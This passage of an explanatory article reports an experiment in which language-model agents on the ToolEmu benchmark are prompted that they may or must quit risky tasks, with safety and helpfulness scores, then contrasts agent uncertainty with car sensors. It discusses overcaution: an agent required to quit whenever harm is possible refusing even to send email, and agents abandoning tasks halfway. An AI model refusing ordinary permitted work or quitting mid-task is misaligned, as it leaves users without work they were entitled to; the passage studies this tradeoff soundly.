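|---|---|---|
| May quit | +0.17 | −0.01 |
| Must quit in stated situations | +0.40 | −0.03 |

On average, the stricter prompt improved safety far more than it reduced helpfulness. The commercial Gemini, Claude and GPT models gained 0.64 in safety, more than the open Llama and Qwen models, though some of them also lost more helpfulness.

The experiment lacks an important control. The stricter prompt mentions negative consequences and careful action several times, and that wording alone may have made the agents more cautious. Plaut plans to add a prompt that stresses safety but does not mention quitting. Without that comparison, the 0.40 measures the effect of the whole prompt, and the option to quit may account for only part of that effect.

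Helpfulness fell only slightly on ToolEmu, but it may fall more on everyday tasks, because ToolEmu concentrates on risky situations with incomplete instructions, where quitting is often right. An agent that must quit whenever it can't rule out harm could reasonably refuse to send any email. Quitting halfway can also do damage, for instance if the agent has cancelled a customer's old booking but not yet made the new one. The theorem on learning without a mentor assumes that abstaining is always safe, which would not be true in that case.

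### Where the comparison with sensors breaks down

When a van hides a pedestrian, a car can average over the places where the pedestrian might be, and slowing down is sensible for all of them. Many gaps in a task description have no response that suits every possibility. Suppose a program needs four unstated settings, each with four equally plausible values. Even an agent that knew these probabilities exactly would guess all four settings correctly only once in 256 attempts, and no cautious value would work for everything the user might have meant. Better inference helps such an agent mainly by showing it that it needs to ask the user.

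Missing text is also harder to notice than a missing image. A car's designers know how many cameras it has, so its software can detect when one stops sending images. Nobody has a complete list of what a request should contain, so if a request leaves out a rule about private files, the agent has to think of that rule before it can notice it is missing.

Independent checks are also harder for a language-model agent to obtain. A radar can expose a camera's errors, but an agent that rereads its own work uses the same model and often the same mistaken premise, and the tests it writes may repeat the mistake. The agent can get a more independent check from a separate database, a test written by someone else, or the person who set the task.

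A language-model agent usually has more time to ask for help than a driver in thick fog, for whom a late request is useless. A coding agent can often wait an hour for a reply with little harm, provided that it asks before it deletes files or sends a payment.
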